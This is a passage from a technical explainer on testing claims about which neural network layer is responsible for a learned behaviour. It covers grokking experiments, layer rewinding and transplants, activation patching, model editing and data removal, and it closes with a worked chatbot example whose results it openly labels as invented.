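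Because of momentum, a batch keeps contributing after its own step. With $\beta = 0.98$, its gradient still has about half its original weight 34 steps later. The formula attributes these delayed effects to the batch that caused them.

The last term gives each layer a contribution from weight decay, which isn't due to any training example. If weight decay shrinks every weight in the small network by 1%, the change in each layer lowers the output for $T$ by about 0.03. A score that only compares training and test gradients omits this contribution.

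The gradient sizes in $q_s$ also depend on the training examples, but the derivation takes them as given. An example that slows later learning by enlarging $q_s$ therefore gets no separate contribution for that effect.

### Accuracy of the totals

Eichin and colleagues checked whether the contributions add up to the model's outputs. They used a nine-layer network that told cats from dogs, a small network for handwritten digits, and a Transformer that added numbers modulo 113. With 10 points on each line, the sums matched the two image networks' answers in 99.7% and 99.8% of cases, but the Transformer's in only 74.8%. With 100 points, they matched all three models' answers every time, and the predicted probabilities were almost identical.

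This test shows that 100 points are enough for these models. It can't confirm how the total is divided among layers, because different divisions can add up to the same total, as they do for the three paths in the table.

A pruning test comes closer to checking the individual contributions. The researchers ranked the digit network's weights by their importance over the whole run, kept the top ones and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. They compared the result with an established method that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. When they removed 70% to 99% of the weights, the two methods had similar accuracy, although theirs did no retraining. Their pruned networks also produced outputs closer to the original model's. Part of that advantage may come from skipping retraining, since retraining itself changes the outputs. The test ranked single weights,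 so it supports comparing layers only indirectly.

### Which layers contribute during grokking

Like Lin's network, the Transformer in these experiments learned modular addition by grokking. It had one attention layer, an MLP with two linear layers, an embedding and a separate unembedding, which Eichin and colleagues call the decoder. They trained it on 4,000 additions and tested it on 2,000 others. By about step 800, training accuracy was nearly perfect but test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy then rose to 100% by step 1,939, when training stopped.

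For each stage of training, the researchers measured each layer's *importance*. They summed the layer's contributions over its weights and the training examples, took the absolute value for each test example and output, and added up the results. Unlike contributions, importances don't add up to the total change in the outputs. If two layers contribute 5 and −5 to the same output, each has an importance of 5, but together they leave the output unchanged.

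The unembedding was the most important layer while the network memorised. The attention and linear layers peaked next, followed by a second peak in the unembedding. Eichin and colleagues interpret this as the start of a general solution in the middle layers. The embedding became important only at this stage, and its importance kept rising slightly until the end, while every other layer became less important. The embedding and unembedding dominated the last phase.

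Weight decay's share of the influence grew during that phase. It was strong in this experiment, shrinking every weight by 0.4% per step, and it acted mainly through the embedding and unembedding. This is consistent with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which reports that a similar Transformer did not grok without regularisation.

That earlier work describes three phases, in which the network memorises, forms a general circuit, and then removes the memorised solution. Eichin and colleagues propose that in the last phase the embedding and unembedding instead adapt to a representation the middle layers have already learned.

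They also split the unembedding's contributions by training example. After memorisation, a training sum began to contribute in a repeating pattern, at first most strongly to sums that differed from it by a multiple of 2. The cycles later became longer, and in the last stages the similarity between predictions mostly followed a single wave with a period of 113. As in Lin's experiment, this pattern may not have originated in the unembedding.

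### Large contributions and causal roles

To test their account, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first linear layer from the trained Transformer into a new one with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 training steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect in five runs. Copying layers from earlier checkpoints also led to rapid generalisation, but with slightly lower final accuracy.

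The embedding and unembedding had the largest contributions in the last phase of training, so choosing layers by that phase alone would have selected them instead of the copied layers. A contribution measures how much changes to a layer moved the output during a given period. If a layer learns something useful early and then hardly changes, its later contributions are small, however much the rest of the network depends on it.

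Training only $v$ in the small network gives the first layer a contribution of exactly zero, although every output depends on $W$. The path kernel divides up only the change from the initial output, so a layer's contribution leaves out the effect of its starting weights.

The embedding and unembedding also had a causal role. When the researchers put the final embedding, second linear layer and unembedding into intermediate checkpoints, accuracy improved by more than 15%. Other combinations made the checkpoints worse. This supports the idea that these layers had adapted to a representation that was already present, though imperfect.

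Rapid learning after a transplant doesn't prove that only the copied layer could hold the solution. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a different layer, the embedding. They trained a small network until it partly generalised, then used its embedding to initialise a larger one. With this embedding, the larger network generalised almost without delay on addition modulo 113.

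Which transplant helps also depends on the task. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a frozen embedding learned from addition sped up learning of expressions such as $2a + b$. For $ab + b$, transplanting a whole Transformer trained on multiplication helped instead.

Lan and colleagues found a similar gap between contributions and causal effects in ResNet-20, a network that classified small photographs. Over all of training, updates to its first and last layers raised the training loss, while updates to every other layer lowered it. Freezing the last layer improved training, but freezing the first did not, because the neighbouring layers then lowered the loss by less. The contributions were accurate for the original run, but they didn't predict how the other layers would respond when a layer was frozen.

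Changing the last layer's momentum also shifted contributions between layers. The less momentum the layer had, the more its updates lowered the loss, until at low enough momentum the neighbouring layers began to raise the loss. Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer had been reacting slightly too late to changes elsewhere. Its harmful contribution in the original run was therefore partly due to this delay, and is weak evidence about the layer's function.

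### Pretraining a language model

Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model. They had 37 checkpoints from the first part of its training, but not the weights at every step or the full training data. At each checkpoint, they assembled a new batch of 3,072 texts in 35 languages, with the same mix as the original batches, and simulated one update. They then divided the resulting change in the loss on an unseen batch among the layers. The change averaged −0.000605, and the sum of the layers' contributions differed from it by less than 0.01% on average.

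Most of the improvement came from MLP layers at first. After about step 60,000, attention layers contributed more, and so did the middle and lower layers. The researchers suggest that the model first builds representations and later gets better at combining information from the context.

It is less clear which MLP layers led in the early phase. According to the main text, the layers near the input came first and those near the output followed, but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, layers near the output drove learning at first. We can't draw a conclusion about the order of depths until this contradiction is resolved, but it doesn't affect the finding that learning shifted from MLP to attention layers.

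The results cover 37 separate updates, fewer than one in a thousand of the model's training steps. Together these updates lower the loss by about 0.02, a tiny part of the improvement in a normal pretraining run. The profile shows which layers a new batch would have improved at those moments. Treating it as the model's history requires assuming that the steps in between had similar profiles.

The calculation also separates the current batch's contribution from momentum's. At a common momentum setting of 0.9, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the averaged gradient in AdamW's update, and earlier batches supply the rest. A checkpoint stores those earlier gradients only as a combined average, so nobody can trace their effect to individual texts. The momentum contributions changed sign from one checkpoint to the next, whereas the batch contributions changed smoothly, so a layer profile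 that included momentum could look quite different.

### Cancellation, retraining and cost

The path kernel doesn't remove confounding across layers, because each term still depends on the other layers' weights at that step. If the attention layer's importance rises at step 500, its own updates may have grown, or the layers after it may have begun to use its output better. Comparing the size of its updates with that of its average gradients can help separate these two causes.

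Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel. If a layer raises an output by 5 early in training and lowers it by 5 later, its total contribution is zero. The contributions of parameters within a layer often cancel too. In ResNet-20, only 50.66% of parameters helped to lower the training loss in an average step, so each layer's total was a small difference between large opposing effects.

Averaging over test examples also hides effects. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) extends the method of Lan and colleagues by splitting the loss along chosen directions in weight space, separately for groups of similar tokens. Along one direction, the loss moved one way for noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my sister, a doctor", and the opposite way for similar phrases such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves were smooth and did not show this. It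 therefore helps to report positive and negative contributions separately, for several stages of training and several kinds of test example.

A contribution also doesn't measure how the output would change if we retrained without an example. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its output, and starts at 0. We train it towards a target of 1 on an example and then on an exact copy, and each step covers half the remaining distance. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so the first example contributes 0.5. Without that example, the copy would have moved the weight from 0 to 0.5, and the final output would be only 0.25 lower. Deng and colleagues measured this second quantity, the change after retraining.

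Eichin and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test how well the contributions they computed predict the results of retraining. For the network that told cats from dogs, the path kernel scored 0.06, and TracIn and TRAK each scored 0.05, so none of them predicted the results well. For the digit network, the path kernel did about as well as TracIn. TRAK did better than both except when the researchers removed only about 0.1% of the examples, in which case the path kernel did best.

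Eichin and colleagues point out that the LDS measures effects across many training runs, whereas their contributions describe one run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a related problem with other attribution methods that follow a training run. Their rankings of individual blocks of training data predicted the results of retraining on the same run, but didn't transfer to other random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Similarly, a layer's contribution in one run is weak evidence about where the same behaviour would develop in another. Eichin and colleagues say that their framework "is not designed to provide causal explanations".

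The amount of computation required limits how finely one can divide the contributions. A complete analysis requires the weights and gradients at every step and, for each step, the test gradient at 100 points. Applying the method to the small models took about 20 hours on a high-end GPU, while training and retraining them took less than 5 hours in total on part of an older GPU.

Two shortcuts reduce this work considerably. If only layer totals matter, we can add up the training gradients before taking the dot product, which gives exactly the same totals. We can also leave out some steps, but the result is then approximate. For the digit network, Eichin and colleagues ranked the steps by how much they changed the loss on held-out images and dropped the bottom 40%. The remaining steps still reproduced the model's predictions accurately, but dropping more made the reconstruction worse.

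## Testing an attribution by changing the layer

A one-layer score predicts the effect of one small training step. Any larger claim about a layer needs an intervention, and each of the four claims needs a different one. For the chatbot that answers cooking questions in rhyme, whose layer 12 has the highest score, these experiments could refute them:

| Claim about layer 12 | Experiment | Comparison | Main way it misleads |
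|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: an update to it would make rhyming more likely | Take one small step on the rhymed recipe with only layer 12 trainable | The same step in each other layer | Larger steps or another optimiser may act differently |
| History: its past updates produced the rhyming | Put back its weights from before the chatbot rhymed | The same for other layers | Old weights may not fit the newer layers around them |
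| Computation: it does the rhyming | Replace its activations with those from a plain answer | Random components of the same size | Other layers may compensate |
| Retrieval: its gradients find the texts responsible | Remove the top-scored texts and train again | Removing as many random texts | Similar texts may remain |

Every experiment also needs a measurement of something unrelated to the behaviour, such as accuracy on history questions. If changing the layer makes a chatbot produce gibberish, the chatbot will also stop rhyming, but that only shows that the layer matters for language in general.

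### Training or freezing one layer

Training with all the other layers frozen tests whether a layer can learn a behaviour by itself. Training with only that layer frozen tests whether the behaviour can develop without that layer learning anything. Both runs should use the original run's starting weights and data.

In the worked example, $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$ with $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, suppose the output for $A = (1, 0)$ should rise from 2 to 3. Training only the output layer can achieve this by changing $v$ to $(1.5, 1)$, and training only the first layer can achieve it by adding ½ to both weights in the first column of $W$, so neither layer in particular has to change. If $W$ were $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$, however, the output layer would receive only zeros for $B = (0, 1)$, and the first layer would have to change to raise the output for $B$ above zero.

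A large layer has more weights to adjust, so a fair comparison also includes training the same number of weights chosen at random from the whole network. Each set of weights needs its own learning rate because gradient sizes vary so much between layers. With a shared rate, training a layer may fail only because the steps were too small.

Both tests are about what training could have done. If the chatbot learns to rhyme with layer 12 frozen, other layers can do the job, but layer 12 may still have done it in the original run. (The influence function with the other layers frozen estimates a small version of the train-one-layer test without any training.)

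Measuring how far each layer's weights moved is a poor substitute for the training runs, because weights can move the same distance with very different effects on behaviour. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The rate was 0.24% before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples and 90.95% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. Yet the weights moved by the same average distance, 0.13, in both fine-tuning runs. They measured the movement of all the trained weights together, but a single layer's movement has the same weakness.

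### Rewinding a layer

*Rewinding* replaces one layer's weights with those from an earlier checkpoint and keeps the other layers as they are. Unlike a one-layer score at the final weights, it can distinguish two training histories that end at the same weights. In the worked example, if training changed only $v$, rewinding $v$ to its starting value of $(0, 0)$ lowers the output for $T = (1, 1)$ from 3 to 0, and rewinding $W$ changes nothing. If training changed only $W$, the results are reversed.

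Combining old and new weights can be misleading because they may not match. Suppose an earlier checkpoint had $W = \mathrm{diag}(4, 2)$ and $v = (½, ½)$. Both checkpoints output 3 for $T$, but the old $v$ with the new $W$ gives 1.5. The network behaved the same at both checkpoints, so this drop isn't evidence that $v$ learned anything in between. The output for $A$ also halves, which is why it helps to measure unrelated inputs.

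In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used three image datasets to test the common belief among researchers that image classifiers memorise odd examples in their last few layers. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them, and trained two convolutional networks and a vision Transformer.

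No layer stood out in the gradients. In every layer, the mislabelled 10% of examples contributed about as much to the length of the gradient as the other 90%. The gradients of the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the time a small network was memorising the wrong labels.

Maini and colleagues then rewound the trained network one layer at a time, restoring that layer's weights from an earlier checkpoint. During ordinary training, accuracy on the mislabelled images stayed below 20% until epoch 30. But rewinding individual layers to checkpoints from before epoch 30 did not remove the memorised labels, and rewinding the final layers had little effect. The layers that mattered most differed between the three architectures and were similar to those that mattered for correctly labelled images.

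This is good evidence against the last-layers theory. It is weaker evidence that the other layers share the memorising, because rewinding one layer at a time would also have little effect if several layers each held enough information. Rewinding pairs or groups of layers would help tell these cases apart.

### Retraining a rewound layer

In a further test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial weights, froze the others and trained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. They let the running averages in the normalisation layers keep updating. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels.

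The reset last layer could reproduce a label it was never trained on, probably because the frozen layers already represented a cat labelled "dog" much like the real dogs. A last layer trained on real dogs would then classify that cat as a dog too. The rest of the network contained enough information, so the reset layer was redundant for memorising the label.

Maini and colleagues stress that if accuracy on the mislabelled images doesn't recover, this doesn't prove the layer was important, because the new training may have found a different solution. In one network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% while the fifth layer was being retrained, but was below 10% by the end.

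The worked example shows why a failure is hard to interpret. If we reset $v$ to zero and retrain it on $A$ alone, it becomes $(1, 0)$, and the output for $T$ is 2 instead of 3. If we do the same to $W$ instead, the output is also 2. Retraining either layer fails to recover the old output because $A$ contains no information about the second input number, so we can't infer from these failures which layer held that information.

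Maini and colleagues also tested individual units. For one image at a time, they removed the most important units until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the units were scattered over many layers. A behaviour can therefore be located fairly precisely in a small set of units that comparing whole layers would not reveal.

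### Planting a behaviour in a known place

A localisation method is easier to judge when the right answer is known. Maini and colleagues built such a case with a variant of dropout, a training technique that switches units off. They kept some units on throughout training and turned others on only for particular examples, which directed memorisation to the example-specific units. When they switched those units off in a network that classifies small photographs, accuracy on mislabelled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network had memorised unusual photographs in the same way.

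In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) introduce the INJ benchmark, which writes a new piece of information into a small, known set of a language model's weights, then checks whether a localisation method finds those weights. Their published code covers four models, from GPT-2 to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

A second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the models had already memorised. The true location of this memory is unknown, so the benchmark tests an attribution by removing the located neurons. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing them often also affected the model's memory of other texts. A drop in the target behaviour therefore does not show that the neurons are specific to it.

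A layer that stayed frozen throughout training can still have the highest score, so anyone using one-layer scores to locate stored information should first test them on information deliberately inserted into a known layer. Success on this test would still leave some doubt, because ordinary training may spread information more widely than deliberate insertion does.

### Transplanting a layer

Rewinding tests whether a model still shows the behaviour without a layer's recent updates. A *transplant* tests whether those updates are enough to produce the behaviour, by copying the layer into a model without the behaviour and measuring whether the behaviour appears. The control is to copy the same layer from a model that had similar training but never learned the behaviour. Copying other layers shows whether the effect is specific to the chosen one.

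The host should normally be an earlier checkpoint of the same run, because separately trained networks can arrange their units differently. For example, a network with $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ and $v = (2, 1)$ computes the same function as the worked example. Swapping its two hidden units changes the output layer to $(1, 2)$ but not the function. If we copy that output layer into the unswapped network, the output for $A$ is 1 instead of 2, so the transplant fails even though both original networks work perfectly.

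Letting the host train after the transplant avoids this problem, but the experiment then tests whether the layer speeds up learning. Eichin and colleagues did this with their modular-addition Transformer, and copying the attention layer led to rapid generalisation. This shows that the layer is a useful starting point, which is a weaker claim than saying it contains the whole behaviour.

### Patching activations

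Rewinding and transplanting change weights. *Activation patching* leaves the weights alone and changes what a layer passes on for one input:

1. Choose two similar inputs, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on the first and save a component's activations.
3. Run the model on the second, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much of the difference between the two outputs the replacement restores.
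5. Repeat in the other direction, and with other components.

In the worked example, $T$ gives hidden values of $(2, 1)$ and an output of 3, and $B$ gives $(0, 1)$ and an output of 1. Replacing $B$'s first hidden value with $T$'s raises the output from 1 to 3, while replacing the second leaves it at 1. But replacing the first raw input number also raises the output to 3. The first hidden unit may only pass on a difference already present in the input, which is a reason to patch both before and after the layer.

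In a network where everything passes through each layer, patching all of a layer's activations at once always restores the full difference, so the result is uninformative whichever layer we choose. In a Transformer, researchers usually patch the output of one attention head or MLP instead, often at a single token.

Patching can also miss a component if others compensate for it. Ye found that removing certain attention heads separately did little damage, but removing them together did a great deal. Patching several components together reduces this risk. Activations from a very different input can themselves cause damage, so the inputs should be similar, and we should also patch random components for comparison.

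### Paragraphs that a language model recites

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) applied gradients, fine-tuning and patching to the same behaviour and got conflicting results. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer language model, on 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens, the model recited the other 50 perfectly for 442 paragraphs and got at most the first 10 right for 12,422.

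The score for each component, such as one head's value matrix, was the largest absolute gradient of the loss on the second half of a paragraph. Unlike an influence score, it doesn't compare two examples. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, but more of their gradient was in the lower layers. The value matrix of one attention head in layer 1 stood out. That head attends mostly to rare words, and the correlation between its attention and word frequency was −0.97.

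Stoehr and colleagues then tried to make the model forget memorised paragraphs while keeping its other continuations unchanged. They took 10 optimiser steps on the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, on a random 0.1%, or on all the weights. Updating the high-gradient weights caused the most forgetting and the least damage to other paragraphs, while updating the random weights hardly worked.

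This experiment confirms that the model is sensitive to those weights, but it is weak evidence that they store the paragraphs. Adam moves every weight by a similar amount at first, so changing the weights with the largest gradients should affect the loss most, wherever the information is stored. The random selection contains the same number of weights but doesn't match their gradients. A stronger control would use the high-gradient weights from another layer or for a different set of paragraphs. The smaller damage is more interesting, although changing only a thousandth of the weights would probably do less damage anyway.

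For patching, Stoehr and colleagues used pairs of prefixes that differed in one token. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. They swapped activations at the changed token between the two versions and measured the effect on the first token that the model then got wrong. Across 50 paragraphs, patching highlighted different components than the gradients did.

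The two findings can both be right. The gradients show where training would most easily change the recitation, and patching shows which activations carry the effect of one altered word. Neither result shows where the model stores the paragraph.

### What a successful edit shows

People often take a successful edit as confirmation that they have found where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether localisation predicts which layer is best to edit. It used causal tracing, a kind of patching that restores activations after corrupting the input, to find the layers that seemed to hold a fact. It then edited facts in various MLP layers and compared how well the edits worked with the tracing results.

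The tracing results didn't help identify which layer to edit to replace one fact with another. Edits worked in layers where, according to the tracing, the model didn't store the fact. The paper also covers variants of the task, such as erasing and amplifying facts. In one of them, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better, since some layers are easier to edit whatever the fact.

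Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the model recalls facts. A layer near the output can override an earlier one, just as a change to $v$ can cancel a change to $W$. Successful editing shows that changing the layer is enough to produce a new answer, but the old answer may have come from somewhere else.

An unsuccessful edit might be the wrong edit in the right place, so Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit to the activations at each location. They give an example in which the evidence from editing looks strong but the localisation clearly fails. A test of one layer should therefore use equally well-optimised edits on the control layers. If the best edit to a random layer works just as well, success at the chosen layer isn't evidence that the behaviour is localised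 there.

The same problem affects *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that evaluations of methods that update only selected weights have not thoroughly examined the trade-off between removing the target knowledge and preserving the rest. To compare layers fairly, we can train each one separately until the model forgets the target equally well, then measure the damage to its other knowledge.

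### Removing the top-scored examples

To test retrieval, researchers remove the examples that score highest at the chosen layer, retrain the model with the same architecture and starting weights, and measure the behaviour. For comparison, they remove the same number of examples in separate runs, chosen at random, by highest whole-network score, or from the top results of a simple word search. They repeat each version with several random seeds because two training runs on identical data can differ.

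A small effect doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. If the chatbot learned from 100 rhymed recipes, removing the best 20 may do nothing because the other 80 are enough. Removing larger and larger groups shows whether this has happened. A large effect shows that the layer's gradients can be used to find useful examples, but not that the layer stores what the model learned from them, as the noise-removal results for frozen embeddings show.

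Li and colleagues trained on only the selected examples instead of removing them. On tasks about emotions and grammar, choosing examples by influence scores produced worse models than choosing them by the similarity of their activations. On arithmetic problems, training on any of the selections worked about as well as training on the full set.

They also mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked which training example each method ranked as most influential for a harmful answer. For Llama 2, plain gradient dot products ranked a harmful example first 95% of the time with 20 harmless examples, but 0.1% of the time with 230. Activation similarity still reached 97.7% with 230. A retrieval test should therefore use a realistic proportion of irrelevant data, since a method can look excellent when half of the candidates are relevant. These comparisons didn't test the layers separately.

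### Surface form or the target property

A score may also reflect something that accompanies the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. For example, layer 12 may respond to a poem's short lines instead of its rhymes. Two 2026 evaluations used controlled data to test for this kind of confusion, but neither compared layers.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the task from the format of the answer. They took five question sets, including general knowledge, school mathematics and predicting the output of code, and put each into seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: yes-or-no judgements, choices between four options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. For each of the 35 combinations, they computed gradients for 64 examples and averaged the cosine similarity between every pair.

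Noisy gradients lower the average cosine between datasets A and B, so to correct for the noise it was divided by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. If these are 0.25 and 0.16, for example, a measured cosine of 0.08 between the datasets becomes 0.4.

Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different tasks with the same class of format, and near zero for the same task in different classes of format. This pattern was already present early in pretraining. It also appeared in data chosen by LESS, the whole-network selection method. For a multiple-choice test, LESS selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the data.

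Kim and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding so that shared words couldn't drive the result, then pooled the gradients of all the remaining layers. Pooling could hide differences between layers, some of which might follow content more closely than others. Repeating the comparison layer by layer would directly test the idea that middle layers carry more abstract influence. So far the evidence for that idea comes mainly from the influence of pretraining texts, whereas Kim and colleagues used examples in the style of fine-tuning data. They also note that matching the format can improve a model's test results, so their finding counts against interpreting the scores as measures of meaning, but not against using them.

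In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the target property.

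The first step mattered because the removal didn't always lower accuracy much. For words such as "any" and "ever", which depend on a negation, it cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. For facts, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, so the models retained most of the facts even without the sentences that seemed to be their source.

| Target property | Highest share found in the top ten |
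|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (which quantities can follow "there are") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "any" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (matching pronouns) | 30% |
| Facts | 35% or 26%, depending on the training data |

Many of the other sentences were related to the target. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. A plain word search found the pronoun sentences every time. K-FAC was the most reliable influence method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

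Sindlinger and colleagues scored whole models and used one random seed, so their results aren't evidence for any particular layer. But their design suits layer comparisons well because the two models need training only once. We can then score the same sentences at every layer and compare how many of the right ones we find with each.

Both evaluations suggest easy controls for the chatbot: an unrhymed recipe printed in short lines and a rhymed recipe printed as ordinary prose. If the unrhymed recipe gets the higher influence score at layer 12, the gradients there are responding to the layout.

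### From hypothesis to verdict

Suppose the chatbot began to rhyme after fine-tuning on 5,000 texts, 100 of which were rhymed recipes. The hypothesis is that layer 12's updates produced most of the rhyming. The procedure is:

1. Write down what would refute the hypothesis. Here, rewinding layer 12 should cut the rhyming by at least half, and rewinding any other layer should cut it by less.
2. Choose the measurements: the share of 500 new cooking questions that the chatbot answers in rhyme, its accuracy on unrelated questions, and its ability to write a poem on request.
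3. Check the score by taking one small step on a rhymed recipe in each layer separately.
4. Rewind each layer in turn to its weights from before fine-tuning.
5. Copy each fine-tuned layer in turn into the model from before fine-tuning.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning with only layer 12 frozen, then with only layer 12 trainable. Use three random seeds, and do the same with a few other layers.
7. To make a claim about computation, patch layer 12's output at the ends of lines, using activations from plain answers.
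8. To make a claim about retrieval, remove the 100 texts with the highest scores at layer 12 and fine-tune again.

These invented results show how the evidence might turn out:

| Test | Rhyming with layer 12 | Rhyming in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | – |
| Rewind one layer | 35% | 82–88% for other layers |
| Transplant one layer | 20% | 0–2% for other layers |
| Fine-tune with one layer frozen | 87% | 86–90% for other layers |
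| Fine-tune only one layer | 70% | 40–75% for other layers |
| Patch at the ends of lines | 84% | 83–88% for other layers |
| Remove 100 texts | 15% | 89% for random texts, 12% for a word search |

Assume that accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed and that the chatbot could still write poems on request. The following patterns help with interpreting these and other results:

| Pattern | What it permits one to say |
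|---|---|
| The small step matches the score, but no other test has an effect | The behaviour is sensitive to training this layer |
| Rewinding this layer removes the behaviour and little else | In this model, the behaviour depends on the layer's updates |
| Rewinding this layer also damages unrelated abilities | The layer matters in general, or its old weights no longer fit |
| Rewinding any single layer has little effect | The behaviour may be spread out or duplicated, so rewind groups of layers |
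| The behaviour develops with this layer frozen | Training can produce it without changing this layer |
| A transplant produces the behaviour and the control transplants don't | The layer's weights are enough in that host |
| Patching has an effect but rewinding doesn't | The layer carries relevant information, and its old weights were good enough for that |
| Removing the top-scored texts has more effect than removing random ones | The layer's gradients find relevant data, wherever the model stores what it learned |

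The results are consistent with the hypothesis about layer 12. Most of this model's rhyming depends on that layer's updates, although the transplant shows that they produce only a little of it by themselves. The chatbot learned to rhyme almost as often when it was trained with layer 12 frozen, so another training run could produce rhyming without these updates. The influence scores identified the right texts, but a word search did slightly better.

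The patching result does not support the claim that layer 12 determines the rhyming words. Layer 12 may instead mark a cooking question as one to answer in rhyme, while other layers determine the words. Patching layer 12's output at the end of the question, before the answer begins, would test this.
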